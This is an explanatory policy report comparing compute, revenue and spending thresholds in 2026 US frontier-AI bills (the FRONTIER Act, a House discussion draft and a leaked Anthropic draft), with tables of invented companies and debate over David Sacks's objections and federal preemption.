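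Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more foreign models, but it could also cover Korean startups, because the computing for a training run of that size costs only about $3.5 million at 2026 prices. A less burdensome option would be to require developers above 10^25 to notify the ministry and share their test results, and to keep the heavier duties for models that look dangerous. For models built with public money, the government could make safety tests a condition of the funding.

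In March 2026 the ministry set up a group of experts from universities, industry and civil society to study improvements to the Act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to examine whether cumulative compute is still a suitable test.

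## 2026: the dispute in Congress over a federal line

In early December 2026 the United States still had no federal law on frontier models, and the main American rules were those of California, New York and Illinois. Congress had spent much of the year arguing about whether to replace them. The main texts were a discussion draft by two House members, the bill they then introduced, and a confidential draft by Anthropic that leaked in October. The House bill's compute threshold is ten times as high as the one in Anthropic's draft, but the bill could still require more of some small developers.

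### From a revenue test to a spending test

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, which legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the draft used the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's binding requirements applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

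The draft may have been more lenient toward small developers than state laws are. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers among the draft's departures from state law. In California, a company that trains a frontier model has some duties even if it has no revenue.

The draft's requirements would not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily operations, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. A commission of House Democrats thought the draft did too little. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, an idea for which Trahan had already faced "significant pushback", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

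On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a narrower bill based on one part of the draft. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the $500 million revenue test with two higher tiers based on both revenue and spending.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
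| Large frontier developer | Those that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay fees; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

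Companies in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it. The middle tier's revenue threshold covers three years, so a company would pass it with average sales of only about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's threshold. In practice, the spending test would therefore determine which companies are in the tier. Companies would repeat the calculation every month, with their affiliates included, and would have 90 days to comply after entering a tier. A fast-growing startup therefore could not spend most of a year in the lower tier, which is possible in California.

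Companies in the lowest tier avoid the framework, the audits and the registration fees. However, the bill allows civil penalties of up to $1 million a day against frontier developers of any size, whereas California's penalty applies only to large ones. A small frontier developer would also have 72 hours to report most incidents, instead of 15 days. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to enter this tier.

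### Who could move the threshold

The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

This gives small developers some certainty. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would know that no official could bring it under the law halfway through. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, so the Under Secretary might find that the threshold had become too high and have to ask Congress to lower it.

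The Center for Data Innovation would rather have Congress direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The definition could then be broadened or narrowed over time, but small developers would no longer be able to tell whether it covers them from the number of computing operations they plan to use.

### Anthropic's threshold

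In June Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that sets a lower compute threshold but adds a money test. It would cover a developer only if

C > 10^25 and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

where C is the compute used to train its models, R its annual revenue from AI and S its annual spending on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The framework also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall.

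The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October also counts models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If so, the bill should also contain the money test, but the spokesperson's statement does not confirm this, and the reporting on the draft focused on its duties and its effect on state laws.

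The table applies the framework and the two House texts to six invented companies. In these examples, each company's yearly figures have stayed the same for three years, all its revenue comes from AI, and it has not started a larger training run than the one listed.

| Yearly revenue | Yearly AI development spending | Largest model (FLOP) | Main duties, June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
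|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $50 million | 3 × 10^25 | No | Not covered | Not covered |
| $20 million | $400 million | 3 × 10^26 | No | Large | Not covered |
| None | $2 billion | 3 × 10^26 | No | Lowest tier | Covered |
| $3 billion | $200 million | 2 × 10^25 | No | Not covered | Covered |
| $2 billion | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Large | Covered |
| $50 billion | $15 billion | 8 × 10^25 | No | Not covered | Covered |

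The company in the second row is a startup with plenty of investment and few sales. The FRONTIER Act would require it to write a safety framework and hire an auditor, while Anthropic's framework would impose no duties on it. The richest company, in the last row, has no duties under either House text because it trains efficiently. The laboratory with nothing to sell spends far more than the FRONTIER Act's middle tier requires, but it stays in the lowest tier because the bill also requires revenue. Anthropic's framework covers the laboratory because it requires either revenue or spending, not both.

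### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the draft the day after it leaked. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would cover developers of much less capable systems. He argued that this would give an advantage to rich laboratories, which could absorb the costs more easily.

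The factor of 100 is correct only if 10^27 is a fair figure for leading models. It may be fair for the largest training runs, but the available evidence suggests it is too high for many others.

| Basis of comparison | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks's figure for leading models | 10^27 | 100 |
| Grok-3, by Epoch AI's estimate | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 | Less than 10 |

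The last row, which includes some models at the frontier, comes from Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December, so Sacks could not have known it when he spoke.

The objection still has force after the factor is corrected, because the threshold matters to any startup that can afford to cross it. Computing for a run of 10^25 operations already costs only about $3.5 million, and the price is falling. If a law had no other test, Sacks would be right that it would eventually cover a great many startups, however much computing the leading laboratories were using by then.

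A revenue or spending test meets most of this objection. Under Anthropic's formula, a company with $20 million in sales and a $50 million research budget would never be covered just because computing got cheaper. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei gave a similar reply in August, during an earlier argument. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and noted that many of the rules it had supported exempt companies below a revenue or spending threshold. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had answered Sacks similarly in 2025. The Decoder quotes his view that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

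Anthropic wants the lower compute threshold because it argues that 10^26 leaves out too much. When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models. Its own disclosure later made that argument much stronger.

Sacks's objection is stronger for established companies that are far from the frontier. The software company in the fourth row of the table spends $200 million a year on AI and has trained one modest model, but its sales put it in the same category as OpenAI. As companies add AI to more of their products, they will also find it harder to say which revenue is "AI-derived". A company with $3 billion in sales can afford a safety framework, so the framework would be an unnecessary cost rather than a threat to its survival. Congress could avoid that cost by covering only developers that exceed a threshold for research spending, say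 $300 million a year, as well as one for revenue, or by exempting developers that show their models are well behind the best.

### A lower threshold with weaker duties

Safety advocates disliked the same draft for a different reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called its requirements for covered companies much weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act.

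| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Outside evaluators | The Under Secretary licenses them and can revoke a licence | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, which the developer can then contest | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
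| Setting new standards | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks and evaluators | The Commerce Department has no such power |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. They would have an incentive to do so because a developer could choose and pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Licensing would reduce the problem but not remove it, because very large developers would choose their own evaluators under the FRONTIER Act too.

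To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The court would weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

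The reference to users does offer some benefit to small firms. A startup that has built its product on one model could lose its business if the government suspended that model overnight. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last up to 45 days, and that officials could skip the advance notice if the danger were too imminent. Forty-five days is a long time for a company with one supplier. But the obvious remedy is to have the court consider both kinds of harm, as Calvin's objection implies.

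Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and rejects its comparison with workplace safety and chemical hazards, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz would let the government stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including companies' security and the risks of AI that automates AI research.

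Sacks wanted the draft to cover fewer companies, and the advocates wanted it to require more of the companies it covered. Legislators can trade one for the other. Suppose one law costs each of 5 companies $20 million a year, and another costs each of 50 companies $2 million. Both cost the industry $100 million a year. If the 5 companies each have $10 billion in annual revenue and the 50 each have $200 million, the first law costs each company 0.2 percent of its revenue and the second costs 1 percent. The second law is harder on smaller firms even though it costs each company a tenth as much.

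However, the two laws would not prevent harm equally well. Thorough inspections of 5 companies would not address a dangerous model at a sixth, and published summaries from 50 companies might not stop a dangerous model at any of them. Strict duties can also only partly make up for a high compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act's safety framework applies only to a developer's models above 10^26 operations, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside it even if the company were in the top tier. Congress could combine the stricter duties with Anthropic's compute threshold and keep a spending test for startups. But a compromise that raised Anthropic's threshold to satisfy Sacks and left its duties unchanged would be weaker than either text.

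### One federal rule or fifty state rules

Both House texts and Anthropic's draft would preempt, or override, some state laws. Supporters often present this as help for small companies, because a startup that sells across the country may have to follow many different state laws, and learning what each one requires is a fixed cost. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, praising the bill's uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork."

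The argument is sound in general but applies poorly to these bills. Only three states had frontier laws in late 2026, all with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A startup whose models fall below that threshold has no duties under these laws, so a federal override would not reduce its obligations. The state laws that do apply to such a company mostly govern uses of AI, such as Colorado's rules on automated decisions. The FRONTIER Act would leave those in place, along with laws that protect children and rules on what state agencies buy. A 20-person firm that sells recruitment software would therefore have to follow the same state laws as before.

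The FRONTIER Act would replace three similar laws with one for the few startups above 10^26 operations, but it could also be stricter on them. For example, the startup in the second row of the earlier table has only basic duties in California. Under the federal bill, it would need the framework, the yearly audit and the registration.

A better argument for federal override is that a single federal definition would protect small developers from laws that states have yet to pass. California's AB 1 would lower the state's compute threshold to 10^25, and other states might choose different figures or ways of counting. But the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. No federal official could lower the threshold either, so only Congress could respond with such rules if small models became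 dangerous.

The June draft's three-year ban was broader and would have helped more startups, since it covered state laws on how companies build AI in general. It would also have blocked state protections without a federal replacement, which probably explains much of the opposition. Anthropic had advised Congress in its own framework not to override state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. Critics of its October draft thought the company had not met that standard. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption wording, which he called "not precise enough".

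### When a regulated company writes the threshold

Like Anthropic, OpenAI offered Congress its own rules. In June it published a plan to write the state frontier laws into federal law and then override them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Companies have long suggested wording to legislators, and the practice has some value here because few congressional staff know how developers train a model or what an evaluation involves. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill.

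Anthropic asked for a threshold of 10^25, which would cover more of its own models, and a financial test that would exempt smaller rivals. It knew how little compute its 2026 models had used, and it could have left most of them uncovered by supporting 10^26. Its choice does not fit well with the usual concern that a company will choose a threshold that hurts its competitors. The one type of competitor that might complain is a young laboratory with more than $1 billion a year to spend and nothing to sell, which would have the same duties as Anthropic without the revenue to pay for them.

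The rules about blocking models give more reason to suspect self-interest. Hashim thinks the draft reflects a company that the Trump administration had targeted and that now wants protection from it. A developer with that experience has a legitimate reason to want a court involved, but the clause also protects the developer when the government is right to block a model.

Anthropic also had better information than legislators. From June until 4 December, it was proposing a compute threshold to legislators who had to rely on outside estimates of its models' training compute, which Kaplan has since said were typically too high. A legislator who believed those estimates could reasonably have thought that 10^26 covered every leading model. To address this, Congress could require large developers to report their training compute to the government in confidence before it sets a threshold. Publishing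 drafts early also helps. Obernolte and Trahan published their discussion draft, and Peters says comments from researchers and civil society groups produced a better bill. Anthropic shared its text with only a few congressional offices, so startups could not object to the threshold until someone leaked the text.

On 7 December Amodei acknowledged mistakes in the process. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text and that he thought his team had gone beyond its task.

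### Where the bills stood in early December

None of the three texts had become law. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced only the frontier part of the June discussion draft as a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative record last saved in September, lists no action after 23 July, when the House referred the bill to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee. Accounts from the autumn still describe the bill as pending. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. No member had introduced Anthropic's draft, which the company was still promising to revise.

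In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were negotiating a fourth text, a bill on catastrophic risks. Semafor considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold, as relayed by Newsquawk (2026). The senators had not published their draft, but the frontier laboratories and advocacy groups were already sending congressional staff comments on it.
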